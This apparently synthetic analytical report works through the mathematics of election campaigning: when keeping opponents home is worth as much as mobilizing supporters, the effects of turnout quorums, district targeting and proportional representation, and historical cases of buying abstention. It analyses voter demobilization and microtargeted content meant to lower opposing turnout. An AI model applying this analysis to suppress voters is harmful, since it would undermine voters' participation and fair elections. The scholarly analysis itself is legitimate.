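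Turnout's effect on uncertainty also changes the value of removing an opponent's vote relative to adding a supporter's. The chance of winning depends on μ/σ, where μ is the expected margin in votes and σ is its standard deviation, so an action can help either by raising the margin or, for a leader, by reducing σ. Suppose σ is proportional to N^k, where N is the number of votes cast. If k is 0, turnout has no effect on uncertainty. If k is 1, a 10% fall in turnout reduces σ by 10%.

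- One more own vote raises μ by 1 and σ by a fraction k/N, so μ/σ changes by about (1 − km)/σ.
- One fewer opposing vote raises μ by 1 and lowers σ by a fraction k/N, so μ/σ changes by about (1 + km)/σ.

Dividing the second change by the first gives

r = (1 + km) / (1 − km)

| How uncertainty about the margin varies with turnout | r at 40% | r at 49% | r at 51% | r at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (k = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
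| With the square root of turnout (k = ½) | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.22 |
| In proportion to turnout (k = 1) | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.50 |

When k is 1, the formula reduces to A/B, the exchange rate for vote share. When the race is tied, m is 0 and r is exactly 1 for any k. In other cases, r differs noticeably from 1 only when one side is well ahead, and extra votes in those races usually have little effect on the chance of winning.

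The right value of k depends on why the forecast might be wrong. If the uncertainty came only from voters' independent decisions, k would be ½. But with a million voters, those decisions produce a standard deviation of at most 1,000 votes, or 0.1% of votes cast. A standard deviation of 3 points must therefore come mainly from errors that affect many people together, such as a poll that misjudges a whole region. Those errors grow roughly in proportion to the number of people misjudged, which suggests that k is close to 1 if those who stay home are typical voters. If they are committed opponents who were certain to vote, their absence removes no uncertainty and r stays at 1.

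Small differences from 1 can still change a decision. The table lists the same three affordable actions as before, for a candidate who leads 505 to 495.

| Action | Expected margin | Chance of winning if σ stays at 30 votes | Chance of winning if σ stays at 3% of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Mobilize 30 | 40 | 90.9% | 90.2% |
| Persuade 18 | 46 | **93.7%** | 93.7% |
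| Demobilize 35 | 45 | 93.3% | **94.0%** |

Persuasion is the better choice if uncertainty is a fixed number of votes, and demobilizing opponents is better if uncertainty shrinks with turnout. The difference is less than half a percentage point in both cases. An optimizer that always takes the top option would still choose based on that difference, so its choice would depend on an assumption about forecasting errors that few users would think to examine.

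### Win numbers and supermajorities

Campaigns often turn the goal of winning into a *win number*, the number of votes they expect to need. In a contest with an expected turnout of 1,000, the win number is 501. If the campaign then maximizes its chance of reaching 501 votes, opposing votes no longer matter and r = 0. This objective is the fixed vote target in Aranson and colleagues' list of six objectives.

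A campaign can reach a fixed vote target and still lose. Suppose a candidate expects 490 votes and her rival 510. Her win number, a majority of those 1,000 votes, is 501, which is 11 more than she expects. If she persuades 11 of her rival's voters to switch, she wins by 501 to 499. If she instead mobilizes 11 supporters who would have stayed home, she loses by 501 to 510, because turnout rises to 1,011 and she now needs 506.

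A careful campaign will therefore recalculate its win number as its turnout forecast changes, which restores the reward for lowering opposing turnout. The candidate's distance from the target is now A − (A + B)/2, or half the margin. One more vote for her improves it by ½, as does one fewer for her opponent, so the exchange rate r is 1. She can win by mobilizing 21 supporters, for a result of 511 to 510, or by keeping 21 opposing voters home, for a result of 490 to 489. If the campaign doesn't update its win number when opposing voters stay home, r is 0.

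More generally, suppose a side needs a fraction t of the votes cast. Its surplus is A − t(A + B). One more own vote adds 1 − t to this surplus and one fewer opposing vote adds t, so

r = t/(1 − t)

A campaign that aims for 52% of expected turnout, to give itself a safety margin, has an r of 1.08. A ballot measure that needs 60% of the votes cast gives its supporters an r of 1.5, so two opponents staying home helps them as much as three more supporters voting. The measure's opponents need only 40%, so their r is 0.67.

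### Turnout quorums

Some referendums also have a *participation quorum*, which means a proposal passes only if it wins a majority and enough people vote. Italy, Poland and Portugal are among the countries that use a 50% threshold in national referendums, according to *Approval vs. Participation Quorums* (Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko, 2023).

A turnout quorum can make a vote against a proposal help it pass. Suppose 2,000 people are eligible, the quorum is 1,001, and 700 people plan to vote Yes and 350 No. If they all vote, turnout is 1,050 and the proposal passes. If 50 of the No voters stay home, turnout falls to 1,000 and the proposal fails, even though Yes has a larger majority than before.

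An *approval quorum* instead requires a minimum number of Yes votes. Denmark, for example, sets one at 40% for constitutional amendments. The table shows how many votes closer to its goal each side gets when Yes is sure of a majority and only the quorum is in doubt.

| Quorum in doubt | Side | One more own vote | One fewer opposing vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Yes | +1 | −1 |
| Participation | No | −1 | +1 |
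| Approval | Yes | +1 | 0 |
| Approval | No | 0 | +1 |

Under a participation quorum, the exchange rate r is −1 for the Yes side, because an opponent's abstention hurts its chances. The exchange rate is not a useful measure for the No side, because an additional No vote hurts that side's chances. The No side benefits from any abstention, including by its own supporters.

Italy's referendum of June 2025 shows a government acting on this incentive. Trade unions and the centre-left opposition backed five proposals, one to shorten the residence requirement for citizenship from ten years to five and four on labour law. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni and her allies opposed them and urged their supporters to boycott the vote. TRT World's *Win for Meloni* reports that she went to a polling station in Rome but did not vote. Returns from about half the polling stations put turnout slightly below 30%,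 far short of the required 50% plus one, and all five proposals failed. The boycott may not have defeated the proposals, since many of the absent voters may have had no interest in them. Turnout figures cannot separate those voters from people who stayed home on Meloni's advice.

In March 2026, Meloni supported the proposed change, a judicial reform that would have amended the constitution, and this time she voted. Italy has no turnout quorum for referendums on constitutional amendments, so the reform's opponents needed a majority and had nothing to gain from a boycott. Turnout was almost 59%, and No won with nearly 54% of the vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Italian voters reject judicial reform in a setback for Premier Giorgia Meloni* (2026).

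Herrera and Mattozzi (2010), in *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda*, model a contest between two parties that spend money to mobilize their supporters. Each party maximizes the value of winning multiplied by its chance of winning, minus what it spends. In their numerical example, a win is worth 4 to each party.

| Participation quorum | Spending by No side | Spending by Yes side | Expected turnout | Chance that Yes wins |
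|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 16% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 0 | 0.96 | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | 0 | 1.19 | 35% | 43% |
| Above 49% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Without a quorum, expected turnout would be 50%. A quorum of 40% reduces it to 35%, so the referendum is expected to miss a quorum it would otherwise have met easily. Herrera and Mattozzi call this the quorum paradox. The 25% quorum also reduces turnout, but it increases the chance that Yes wins. The No side accepts its lower chance of winning because it saves all the money it would have spent on mobilization. An optimizer that maximized only win probability and had to spend its budget would not have this reason to stay idle.

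Evidence from referendums fits the prediction that quorums discourage voting. *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout* examines all referendums from 1970 to 2007 in countries that now belong to the European Union, and finds that a participation quorum increases abstention by more than ten percentage points. Countries with and without quorums may differ in other ways, but local votes in Oregon show the perverse effect more directly. From 1997, local property tax measures there needed 50% turnout. Of 1,117 measures, 141 failed because of that rule, according to figures cited by Herrera and Mattozzi. Half of those 141 would have passed if the missing voters had voted No.

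Maniquet and Morelli (2010), in *Approval Quorums Dominate Participation Quorums*, argue that a quorum should count Yes votes instead of turnout. Under an approval quorum, a No voter can no longer help a proposal pass by voting against it. In their model voting has no cost, so No supporters have no reason to stay home. Vorobyev and colleagues add a cost of voting and find that No supporters may abstain under either type of quorum, since their votes are unlikely to be needed if the proposal is likely to miss its quorum anyway. The approval quorum also leaves the No side with a strong reason to keep Yes voters home. When only the quorum is in doubt, the No side gets one vote closer to winning with each Yes voter who stays home but gains nothing by mobilizing its own supporters.

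## Winner-take-all districts and where the incentive falls

Many elections are made up of separate contests. Britain elects each member of the House of Commons from a separate district, and all but two American states give all their presidential electors to the candidate who wins the state. A party in such an election has to decide how and where to spend its money, and the location can matter far more than the method.

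Inside each district, the result for a single contest still holds. The party's chance of winning the seat depends on its margin there, so r is 1, apart from the small effects that turnout can have on uncertainty. But a vote is worth more in some districts than in others. If the party wants as many seats as possible, then

value of a vote = chance that it decides the district

If the party wants a majority of the seats, a district matters only when the others leave the majority open, so

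value of a vote = chance that it decides the district × chance that the district, if tied, decides the majority

In both formulas, the vote can be one that the party gains or one that its rival loses.

### Three districts

Suppose a legislature has three seats, and the same number of people vote in each district. A party expects a tie in the first district, a 5-point loss in the second and a 20-point win in the third. The errors in its margin forecasts are independent, each with a standard deviation of 4 points. The weights in the table are scaled so that a vote in the tied district is worth 100.

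| District | Chance of winning it | Weight for expected seats | Chance that it decides the majority | Weight for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 50% | 100 | 89% | 100 |
| Trailing by 5 | 10.6% | 46 | 50% | 26 |
| Leading by 20 | 99.99997% | 0.0004 | 50% | 0.0002 |

The weights for expected seats come from the height of the normal curve at a tied result. If a campaign trails by 5 points, a tie is 1.25 standard deviations from the expected result, and the curve there is 46% as high as at its peak. If it leads by 20 points, a tie is 5 standard deviations away, and the curve's height is close to zero.

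The majority column also accounts for the chance that a district decides the majority, which it does if the party wins exactly one of the other two. The party is almost certain to win the safe seat, so the tied district is decisive if the party loses the trailing one (an 89% chance), and the trailing district is decisive only if the party loses the tied one (a 50% chance). This lowers the trailing district's weight from 46 to 26.

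When an opposing voter stays home, this party gains about 480,000 times as much in the tied district as in the safe district.

These weights apply to small changes. To see the effect of spending a whole budget, suppose 1,000 people vote in each district and the party can afford one of the three actions from the running example, in one district. Before it acts, the party has a 55.3% chance of a majority.

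| Action | In the tied district | In the trailing district | In the safe district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilize 30 | 79.7% | 65.4% | 55.3% |
| Persuade 18 | **83.5%** | 68.2% | 55.3% |
| Demobilize 35 | 82.9% | 67.7% | 55.3% |

Even the worst action in the tied district is worth more than the best action anywhere else. Persuasion is narrowly the best action in both contested districts because it adds the most to the margin. Actions in the trailing district are worth more than its weight of 26 would suggest, because each vote gained there brings the district closer to a tie, while each vote gained in the tied district moves it further from one.

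A party that used its average vote share across districts as a stand-in for seats would instead target the safe district. One fewer opposing vote there adds about 0.060 percentage points to its share, compared with 0.050 in the tied district and 0.048 in the trailing one. Keeping 35 opponents home in the safe district would raise that average the most but would not improve the party's chance of a majority.

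Real parties usually want both a majority and more seats. In *The Race to the Base*, Bernhardt, Buisseret and Hidir (2018) model parties that receive a large fixed reward for winning a majority and a further reward for each additional seat, with or without a majority. They report that in the 2017 British election, Jeremy Corbyn, the Labour leader, made 52% of his campaign visits to seats that Labour already held. Labour had won 32 of those 36 seats by 20 points or more in 2015. The visits seem puzzling because they would have been nearly worthless if the same margins had been forecast for 2017.

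But Prime Minister Theresa May began the campaign 39 points ahead of Corbyn in personal popularity and was visiting Labour seats herself, so a seat that Labour had won by 20 points might have been in danger. Whether a district is contested depends on the current forecast and its uncertainty, and the last result is only one guide to both.

### District size and the value of a vote

The three districts cast equal numbers of votes. If they hadn't, the weights would need another adjustment, because one vote changes the percentage margin more in a small district than in a large one.

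If two single-member districts are tied and the forecast for each has a standard deviation of 4 points, a single vote is twice as likely to decide the one that casts 125,000 votes as the one that casts 250,000. The two could easily have the same population, since mapmakers generally equalize the number of residents, not voters. A party that ranks districts by value per vote will therefore favor those where turnout is already low. Each further abstention also makes the remaining votes slightly more valuable.

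In a US presidential election, one vote is less likely to decide a larger state, but larger states have more electors, which roughly offsets the difference. The offset is incomplete because each state gets one elector per House member plus two for its senators. A state with one House member has three electors, while a state with 20 has 22, or 1.1 per House member. In a comment on The Monkey Cage's *The electoral college favors voters in small states (on average)* (2012), the statistician Andrew Gelman wrote that the Electoral College gives campaigns relatively more incentive to visit small states than a national popular vote would.

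This advantage is small compared with the effect of closeness. The bonus for senators roughly triples the weight of a vote in the smallest states, while a 20-point lead in the three-district example divides a vote's weight by hundreds of thousands. Mihaley (2025), in *Measuring the Strategic Value of States in the U.S. Electoral College*, criticizes the traditional measures of a state's power on similar grounds. The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices count the ways coalitions of states can reach the 270 electors needed to win, but do not account for how close the vote is within each state. An optimizer weighted by either index would send the most effort to California, which neither candidate visited in 2020.

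### When one surprise moves every district

The analysis so far assumes that polling errors in different districts are independent. In practice, a late scandal or a flaw in polling methods can make the polls wrong in many districts at once, and this changes which districts are likely to decide a majority.

Suppose half the variance in each of the three forecasts comes from a surprise that all the districts share. The trailing district's weight for a majority then falls from 26 to 12. If that district is close, the party has done better than expected there, and has probably won the tied district as well. If all the errors are shared, the weight falls to 0, because when the trailing district is level, the party is 5 points ahead in the tied one and already has its majority. The weights for expected seats do not change, since each seat counts whatever happens elsewhere.

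The economist David Strömberg modeled US presidential campaigns in an early draft titled *The Electoral College and Presidential Resource Allocation* (2001). Each of two candidates divides a fixed number of campaign days among the states. The vote in a state depends on its voters' existing leanings, the difference between the two candidates' efforts there, and both kinds of surprise, one confined to the state and one national. Each candidate maximizes the chance of winning a majority of electors.

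The value of campaigning in a state then depends on a quantity that Strömberg calls Q. It measures how likely the state is to be decisive in the Electoral College and, at the same time, to have a close vote of its own. If extra days in a state have diminishing returns of a particular form (logarithmic), the solution is simple:

share of campaign days spent in a state = Q for that state ÷ sum of Q over all states

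Both candidates choose the same allocation, even though one may be well ahead.

To check what Q measures, Strömberg simulated each election from 1988 to 2000 a million times. He counted how often each state was decisive and its winner had no more than 51% of the vote. These counts, adjusted for the number of electors, had a correlation of 0.994 with Q. In the simulations based on polls from September 2000, Florida, Michigan, Pennsylvania, California and Ohio met both conditions most often, each in 2.2% to 3.4% of the simulations.

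The best state to target is one likely to be close when the national race is also close, which may not be the state that looks closest. Suppose the Republicans lead 60–40 nationally. A state at 60–40 will be close exactly when the national race has become close. A state at 50–50 is more likely to be close, but often in an election the Republicans have already won. Strömberg's estimates put the best target about halfway between, at 55–45. If the national race is even, the best target is an evenly split state. In September 2000, when Al Gore had a small lead, the ideal state was one where he expected 50.8%.

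Uncertainty about the electoral vote also has a smaller effect. A candidate who is behind nationally wants the number of electors each side wins to be less predictable, while a candidate who is ahead wants it to be more predictable. Both therefore give extra attention to large states where the national leader is ahead. In 2000, this favored Michigan over New Mexico, which was about as close but had far fewer electors.

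The model fits the 2000 campaign well. Visits correlated with Q at 0.91, and eight of the model's top ten states for campaign attention were also in the candidates' top ten. The published version, *How the Electoral College Influences Campaigns and Policy* (Strömberg 2008), reports a correlation of 0.9 for both 2000 and 2004.

Some of that agreement comes from state size, since almost any sensible model would predict more visits to big states. The correlation for visits per elector, a harder test, was still 0.81 in 2000, but it was 0.58 in 1992, 0.25 in 1988 and 0.12 in 1996. Strömberg suggests that the 1988 and 1996 races were too lopsided for candidates to care only about winning or to work out which states mattered. The model seems to be a good guide only to close elections.

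It also assumes that everyone votes, as Miller (2025) points out in *Motivated or Mobilized?*, so it cannot distinguish persuading an opponent's supporter from keeping that supporter home. Its weights should still apply to both, because Q determines the value of a larger share of a state's two-candidate vote, and a candidate can raise that share either way.

### How concentrated campaigns have become

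Presidential campaigns have become more concentrated in a few states. *The Electoral College* (Strömberg 2024) compares the campaigns of 1976 and 2020. In 1976, California and New York received the most candidate visits, with 12% and 10% of the total. In 2020 they received none, and Florida and Pennsylvania received the most. Inequality in visits per voter, measured by the Gini coefficient, more than doubled. The pandemic reduced travel in 2020, but inequality was nearly as high in 2016. Three out of four states now regularly see almost no campaigning.

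By changing one feature of his model at a time, Strömberg finds that giving states electors in exact proportion to their voters leaves the inequality virtually unchanged. The main cause is the winner-take-all rule. The inequality has grown since 1976 because states have become more politically different and polling has improved.

The three-district example shows why better polling would have this effect. With a standard deviation of 4 points, a vote in the trailing district is worth 46% as much as one in the tied district to a party that wants seats. If better forecasts halve the standard deviation to 2 points, the figure falls to 4%, because the party can be much more confident that it will lose the trailing district. A campaign optimizer with a more accurate forecast will therefore concentrate its efforts more on close districts, including any effort to keep opponents home.

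Advertising follows the same pattern. Miller defines battlegrounds as the ten states with the most television advertising in each presidential election from 2008 to 2020.

| | Ten battleground states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Share of television advertising | 87% | 13% |
| Average margin | 2.5 points | 10.2 points |
| Turnout | 62.6% | 56.5% |

Miller picks these states by their advertising, so their high share of it does not by itself show that campaigns respond to closeness. The difference in margins is better evidence. Campaign insiders describe a similar pattern. *How the campaigns battle for electoral college victory* (Grossmann 2024), a podcast interview, presents research by the political scientist Daron Shaw on campaigns from 1952 to 2020. He finds that both sides now largely agree on a shrinking list of battlegrounds.

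Miller estimates that about a third of those states' 6.1-point lead in turnout comes from voters' sense that their vote counts for more in a close race, and about two thirds from the campaigns. In his model, a candidate's effort can raise turnout among supporters and weaken the other side's enthusiasm. Miller calls the second effect persuasion, but this report counts it as demobilizing, because voters in the model can't change sides and an opposing voter who loses enthusiasm can only stay home.

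Overall, the campaigns raised turnout in the places where they spent the most. Miller puts the increase at 4 to 5 percentage points in pivotal states, and Strömberg cites an estimate of 7 to 8 points for highly targeted states in 2012. These are net figures, so the campaigns could have kept some voters home while bringing out a larger number. But the figures do rule out the simple prediction that turnout must fall wherever an absent opponent is most valuable. With r at 1, a new supporter is worth as much as an absent opponent in those places.

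US trade policy favors swing states less heavily than presidential campaigns do. Ma and McLaren estimate that it gives a voter outside the swing states 77% as much weight as a voter in one. Congress has a large say in policy, and its members come from every state, while a presidential campaign can ignore safe states.

### Small margins with large consequences

Winner-take-all rules also allow a smaller number of votes to change a national result. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Gore would have won the state if he had gained 538 votes, if Bush had lost 538, or if 269 Bush voters had switched to Gore. Strömberg reports that a presidential election is about 40 times as likely to be decided by a thousand votes or fewer under the Electoral College as under a national popular vote, mainly because a single state has far fewer voters than the whole country.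 According to Geruso and Spears, the Electoral College has tended to produce close elections throughout American history.

Grofman and Feld, in *Thinking About the Political Impacts of Electoral College*, relate an argument that this gives people a considerable incentive to commit fraud in large, competitive states. Strömberg mentions a safeguard: both parties usually hold some power in a swing state's legislature and courts, so officials would find it difficult to rig a count without being caught. Fraud is therefore hardest in the states where it would be most valuable. The safeguard works less well against attempts to discourage or mislead voters, since a campaign can send messages without help from officials. The arithmetic cannot show whether campaigns have aimed such messages at battleground states, which would take evidence from actual cases.

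### A single national vote

Districts concentrate the reward for lowering opponents' turnout, but the reward exists even without districts. If the candidate with the most votes nationwide wins, the national margin decides the result, and r is 1 for every voter, wherever they live. r is also 1 for a campaign that maximizes its national margin.

If the votes from all three districts are pooled, with 1,000 votes in each, the party leads by 1,575 votes to 1,425. A message that kept 4% of opposing voters home in any one district would remove 20 opposing votes in the tied district, 21 in the trailing one and 16 in the safe one. The trailing district is now the best target, by a small margin, because it has the most opponents. If opponents in the safe district were cheaper to reach, the party might target them instead. Under winner-take-all rules, no realistic difference in cost could have made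 that worthwhile.

Strömberg expects the same of visits and advertising. Some places would still get more attention than others under a national vote, because swing voters are not spread evenly, but the inequality would be far smaller. The district method that Maine and Nebraska use for most of their electors would not achieve this, because it would replace battleground states with battleground districts and leave the safe ones as neglected as before.

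A national vote gives a campaign one incentive that winner-take-all districts do not, because a party gains when turnout drops across a whole region that leans toward its rival, even if the cause affects both sides equally. If turnout falls by 4% among both supporters and opponents in the trailing district, the result there goes from 475–525 to 456–504. The party still loses the district by 5 points, but its overall lead in a national count grows by 2 votes. The same fall in the safe district would shrink that lead by 8. Under winner-take-all rules, the region keeps its full number of seats or electors however few people vote.

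### Proportional representation

Proportional representation also removes the local contest. If a country awards all its seats in proportion to the national vote, one fewer opposing vote raises a party's share by the same amount wherever the voter lives. The exchange rate r is then s/(1 − s), as for any share of votes cast. The party in the three-district example has 52.5% of the total vote, so its r is 1.11 in all three districts.

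With single-member districts, one more point of margin in the tied district adds about 0.1 expected seats. If the three seats were instead divisible and awarded by national vote share, the same votes would add about 0.005 seats, a twentieth as much. The reward would fall to about a ninth of its former size in the trailing district and rise from almost nothing to 0.005 seats in the safe district. Proportional representation therefore spreads the incentive across more districts but makes it much weaker in those that used to decide the election.

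Political scientists have disagreed about which of these two effects matters more for mobilization. Rainey, in *Strategic Mobilization*, quotes G. Bingham Powell's 1982 argument that proportional representation gives parties a reason to mobilize everywhere, while single-member districts lead them to neglect hopeless areas. Rainey argues that disproportional districts encourage mobilization. The example is consistent with both arguments, since a party under proportional representation has some reason to work in the safe district but a much weaker reason to work in the other two.

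Most proportional systems divide the country into districts with several seats each, so some local closeness remains. Cox, Fiva and Smith (2018), in *Measuring the Competitiveness of Elections*, break down a party's incentive to work in a district into three parts and multiply them:

benefit of effort = votes gained per unit of effort × seats gained per vote × value of the seats

where they measure votes and seats as shares. The middle term depends on how far the party is from gaining or losing a seat. With one seat and two parties, a party can win almost half the vote and get nothing. With four seats, under the D'Hondt formula for dividing them, any party with more than 20% is sure of one. As districts gain seats, some party is nearly always close to winning another, and districts come to resemble one another in competitiveness.

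In 1919, Norway replaced single-member districts with proportional representation in larger ones. Cox, Fiva and Smith (2016), in *The contraction effect*, followed the same local areas through the reform. They predicted that parties would spread their efforts more evenly and that differences in turnout would therefore shrink, and the results supported this. Comparing the same places before and after the reform is more convincing than comparing countries, although the study infers the parties' efforts largely from turnout.

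A 2018 paper by Cox and colleagues adds evidence from Switzerland, where some districts elect one member and others elect many. In single-seat districts, turnout is higher when the contest is closer, but this relationship weakens as the number of seats grows. One explanation is that parties in large districts always have a reason to work hard. Another is that nearly all large districts may be close, which would leave too little variation for a study to detect an effect of closeness. Cox and colleagues accept that both may be true.

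Larger districts also affect which campaign methods are most efficient. In one example, a party with no votes wants its first seat, and each district has 1,000 voters per seat. If each advertisement wins over 10% of a district's voters, the party needs five advertisements in a one-seat district but only two in a four-seat district. If it contacts voters individually and persuades half of them, it needs 1,000 contacts in the one-seat district and 1,600 in the four-seat district. Surveys from Norway and Switzerland fit this pattern, with fewer voters in larger districts reporting personal contact with campaigns or candidates. AI text-message canvassers may weaken the pattern by making personal contact cheap enough to use across a large district.

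## From incentive to choice through cost, targeting errors and the rival's response

When r is 1, a campaign gains as much from one fewer opposing vote as from one more vote of its own. But the two changes can cost very different amounts, and a campaign with a limited budget looks for the most value per dollar. It may therefore still have no interest in keeping opponents home.

### The cost rule

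Write c_M for the cost of getting one more supporter to vote and c_D for the cost of keeping one person home. If everyone who stays home is an opponent and nobody reacts, demobilizing is a better use of money than mobilizing when

r / c_D > 1 / c_M

At r = 1, a campaign prefers keeping an opponent home only if that costs less than bringing out a supporter. At r = 1.5, it can cost up to 50% more.

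In practice, a campaign may keep some of its own supporters home by mistake. It may also anger opponents who would otherwise have stayed home, so that they vote. Let g again be the fraction of those kept home who back the rival, and let b be the number of extra opponents who vote in reaction for each person kept home. The rule becomes

[r(g − b) − (1 − g)] / c_D > 1 / c_M

To compare demobilizing with persuasion, replace the right-hand side with (1 + r)/c_P, where c_P is the cost of persuading one opposing voter.

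With r at 1, the numerator of the first fraction is 2g − 1 − b. Each mistake therefore lowers the campaign's margin by two votes, because an opponent it meant to keep home still votes and a supporter does not. Each opponent who votes in anger lowers the margin by one vote.

In the running example, the campaign could spend its budget to keep 35 opponents home or persuade 18, and persuasion improved its margin by one vote more. If demobilizing became slightly cheaper, the same budget could keep 40 home.

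| Action | Own votes | Opposing votes | Margin in votes | Share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade 18 | 618 | 382 | 236 | 61.8% |
| Keep 40 home, all opponents | 600 | 360 | **240** | **62.5%** |
| Keep 40 home, 3 of them supporters | 597 | 363 | 234 | 62.2% |
| Keep 40 opponents home, 5 others vote in anger | 600 | 365 | 235 | 62.2% |

A campaign that maximizes its margin would choose to demobilize opponents if its targeting were perfect, but either three targeting mistakes in 40 or five angry opponents would be enough to make persuasion better. A campaign that maximizes its vote share would still prefer demobilizing after six mistakes, but would switch to persuasion at the seventh.

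A get-out-the-vote drive can make the same kind of mistake by bringing out people who vote for the rival, and each mistake also loses the campaign two votes of margin. Targeting errors therefore make demobilizing less attractive mainly when the alternative is persuasion, because arguing with someone who already agrees usually wastes money but not votes.

The cost c_D should also include later losses the campaign risks. Suppose a campaign can keep an opposing voter home for $10 or mobilize a supporter for $20. If each attempt to keep someone home carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a $20,000 penalty, the expected penalty adds $20, which raises the full cost to $30 and makes mobilizing cheaper. A program with a budget for messages would compare $10 with $20 unless someone had included the penalty in its prices.

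A close race raises the value of both actions equally, so closeness does not affect which one a campaign chooses within a district. It does matter when a campaign decides whether to take a legal risk at all. A possible fine might easily deter a campaign in a safe district but not in a tied one.

### What a party can check

Some parties have faced this choice with actual prices, as *political machines*, which give people money or goods in return for electoral support. *Varieties of Clientelism* (Gans-Morse, Mazzuca and Nichter, 2014) models a machine that wants the most net votes for its budget, which makes it a margin optimizer. In the paper's example, the machine has $100 and 12 people it could pay.

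| Strategy | Who receives the payment | Net votes per person | Price of each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote buying | Opposing voters, to switch | 2 | $10, $40, $50 |
| Turnout buying | Supporters who would abstain, to vote | 1 | $10, $20, $35 |
| Abstention buying | Opposing voters, to stay home | 1 | $10, $30, $35 |
| Double persuasion | Nonvoters who do not favor the machine, to vote for it | 1 | $10, $25, $40 |

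The machine does best to pay the cheapest person in each row, then the $40 opponent to switch and the $20 supporter to vote. This uses the full $100 and yields eight net votes. Only $10 pays for abstention, even though r is 1.

The same prices lead to different purchases under other objectives. A machine that maximized its own vote count would pay nobody to stay home. One that maximized vote share would keep to the original list until r passed 2, at about 67% of the vote. It would then stop paying the $10 nonvoter and the $20 supporter, and spend the $30 on a second abstention.

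In the full model, the amount the machine must pay each person depends on how strongly she prefers one party and how much trouble voting is for her. Suppose an opposing voter would need $12 to switch sides. A switch moves the margin by two votes, so each net vote costs $6. If she barely thinks voting is worth the effort, $1 might keep her home, and buying her abstention is cheaper. If she values voting more and would need $8 to stay home, buying the switch is cheaper per net vote. The machine buys an abstention only when it costs less than half as much as a switched vote.

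All of this assumes that the machine can check what it paid for. Under a secret ballot, it can see whether someone went to the polls but not how she voted. This makes vote buying and double persuasion harder to enforce, but not payments for turnout or abstention. If the machine in the example could not check anyone's choice at all and gave up both vote buying and double persuasion, it could get at most four net votes. The cheapest way to get four would be to pay two supporters to vote and two opponents to stay home, which would raise its spending on abstention from $10 to $40.

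Rural New York seems to have gone through a change of this kind around 1890. In *Turnout and Rural Corruption*, Cox and Kousser (1981) examined the state's turnout from 1870 to 1916, along with newspaper election stories from the period, to explain why turnout fell in the northern United States around the turn of the century. According to Gans-Morse and colleagues' account of the findings, newspaper reports of payments to stay home became more common after the secret ballot arrived. This suggested an alternative to the existing theory that the secret ballot had reduced rural corruption and so removed purchased votes from the totals. A Democratic state chairman explained the appeal of paying people to stay home: "if he stays home you know you have got the worth of your money".

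Newspaper stories are an imperfect measure of bribery, since they depend on what reporters heard and what editors chose to print. The results were also puzzling because payments that raised a party's own vote stayed about as common as before, although the secret ballot should have made vote buying less attractive. Gans-Morse and colleagues point out that this category combined vote buying with turnout buying. In their model, secrecy reduces vote buying and increases turnout buying, so the total could stay level.

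A party can watch a supporter arrive at the polls as easily as it can check that an opponent stayed home, so ease of checking alone does not favor buying abstention over buying turnout. *The Machine Works* notes that buying supporters' turnout is plausibly cheaper than buying opponents' abstention and less likely to bring legal sanctions. Under the cost rule, a secret ballot raises c_P relative to both c_D and c_M, but the comparison between c_D and c_M may still favor mobilization.

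Compulsory voting, by contrast, raises the price of keeping an opponent home, because abstainers face a fine. It also brings weakly committed opponents to the polls, where the machine can pay them cheaply to switch. Gans-Morse and colleagues therefore predict less abstention buying and more vote buying. An experiment in Peru fits the prediction about vote buying. After the government cut its fines for not voting, from about $50 to as little as $6 in the poorest districts, a researcher told some voters about the change. Turnout and vote buying both fell. The study did not measure abstention buying. According to one historical account, Belgium adopted compulsory voting in 1893 partly to prevent abstention buying.

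The model also predicts that a machine will buy fewer abstentions as its support grows, because it then has more supporters who would vote for a small payment. But under vote share, r rises as a party's lead grows. Popularity can therefore make an opponent's absence more valuable to a party while also giving it more supporters whose turnout is cheap to buy.

### Truthful content that lowers turnout

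A campaign can also lower opposing turnout without paying or deceiving anyone. Eldar and Hidir (2025), in *Political Influence Through Microtargeting*, study a politician who chooses which groups will see political content online. The content, which includes no falsehoods and no information about the candidates' platforms, prompts voters to think about an issue and so learn something about their own preferences. A voter then turns out if the advantage she now sees in her preferred candidate exceeds her cost of voting.

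In their example, Lucy leans toward candidate A and Ryan leans equally strongly toward candidate B. Each has a 73% chance of voting for the preferred candidate and otherwise abstains. If Lucy sees the content, there is a four-in-five chance that it confirms her leaning and raises her probability of voting to 80%, and a one-in-five chance that it makes her doubt her leaning and lowers that probability to 39%. On average, her probability of voting falls to 72%. The content has the same effect on Ryan, so candidate A should show it to him but not to Lucy.

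Average turnout falls because of how voting costs vary. Let d be the advantage a voter sees in her preferred candidate, and let F(d) be the probability that her cost of voting is below d, in which case she votes. New information raises or lowers d without changing its average. If costs just above d are rarer than costs just below it, a rise in d increases her chance of voting by less than an equal fall reduces it. Making people reconsider then lowers their turnout on average, so a campaign would rather do this to its opponents' supporters than to its own.

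If higher voting costs are more common than lower ones, the campaign should instead show the content to its own side. When costs cluster around a middle value, as in the example, each politician targets both mild supporters and strong opponents. Lower voting costs generally favor demobilizing, because more voters then see an advantage well above the typical cost.

Eldar and Hidir find that a campaign does best by targeting groups that favor the opponent if voting costs follow an existing estimate of real costs, in which higher costs are steadily rarer. This result depends heavily on the shape of the estimated distribution, and the effect on each person may be small, at about one percentage point in the example. Real campaigns also choose slanted content, while the content in the model can push a voter either way. Still, banning false statements would not remove the incentive that Eldar and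 Hidir describe.

### When parties adjust their platforms

A party's platform can also lower its opponents' turnout, because people have less reason to vote against a party that offers them much of what they want. *Taxes and Turnout* (Bierbrauer, Tsyvinski and Werquin, 2022) models two parties that choose platforms knowing that this will affect who votes. Each balances bringing out its own supporters against giving the other side's supporters less reason to turn out. The second aim matters more to a party with an edge, so a party that becomes more popular may adopt policies that favor its opponents' supporters.

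A concession of this kind can also discourage the party's own supporters, so it has to affect the two sides unequally. The leader in the running example would raise its vote share if opponents dropped out at any higher rate than supporters, but it would increase its margin only if they dropped out at more than one and a half times the supporters' rate.

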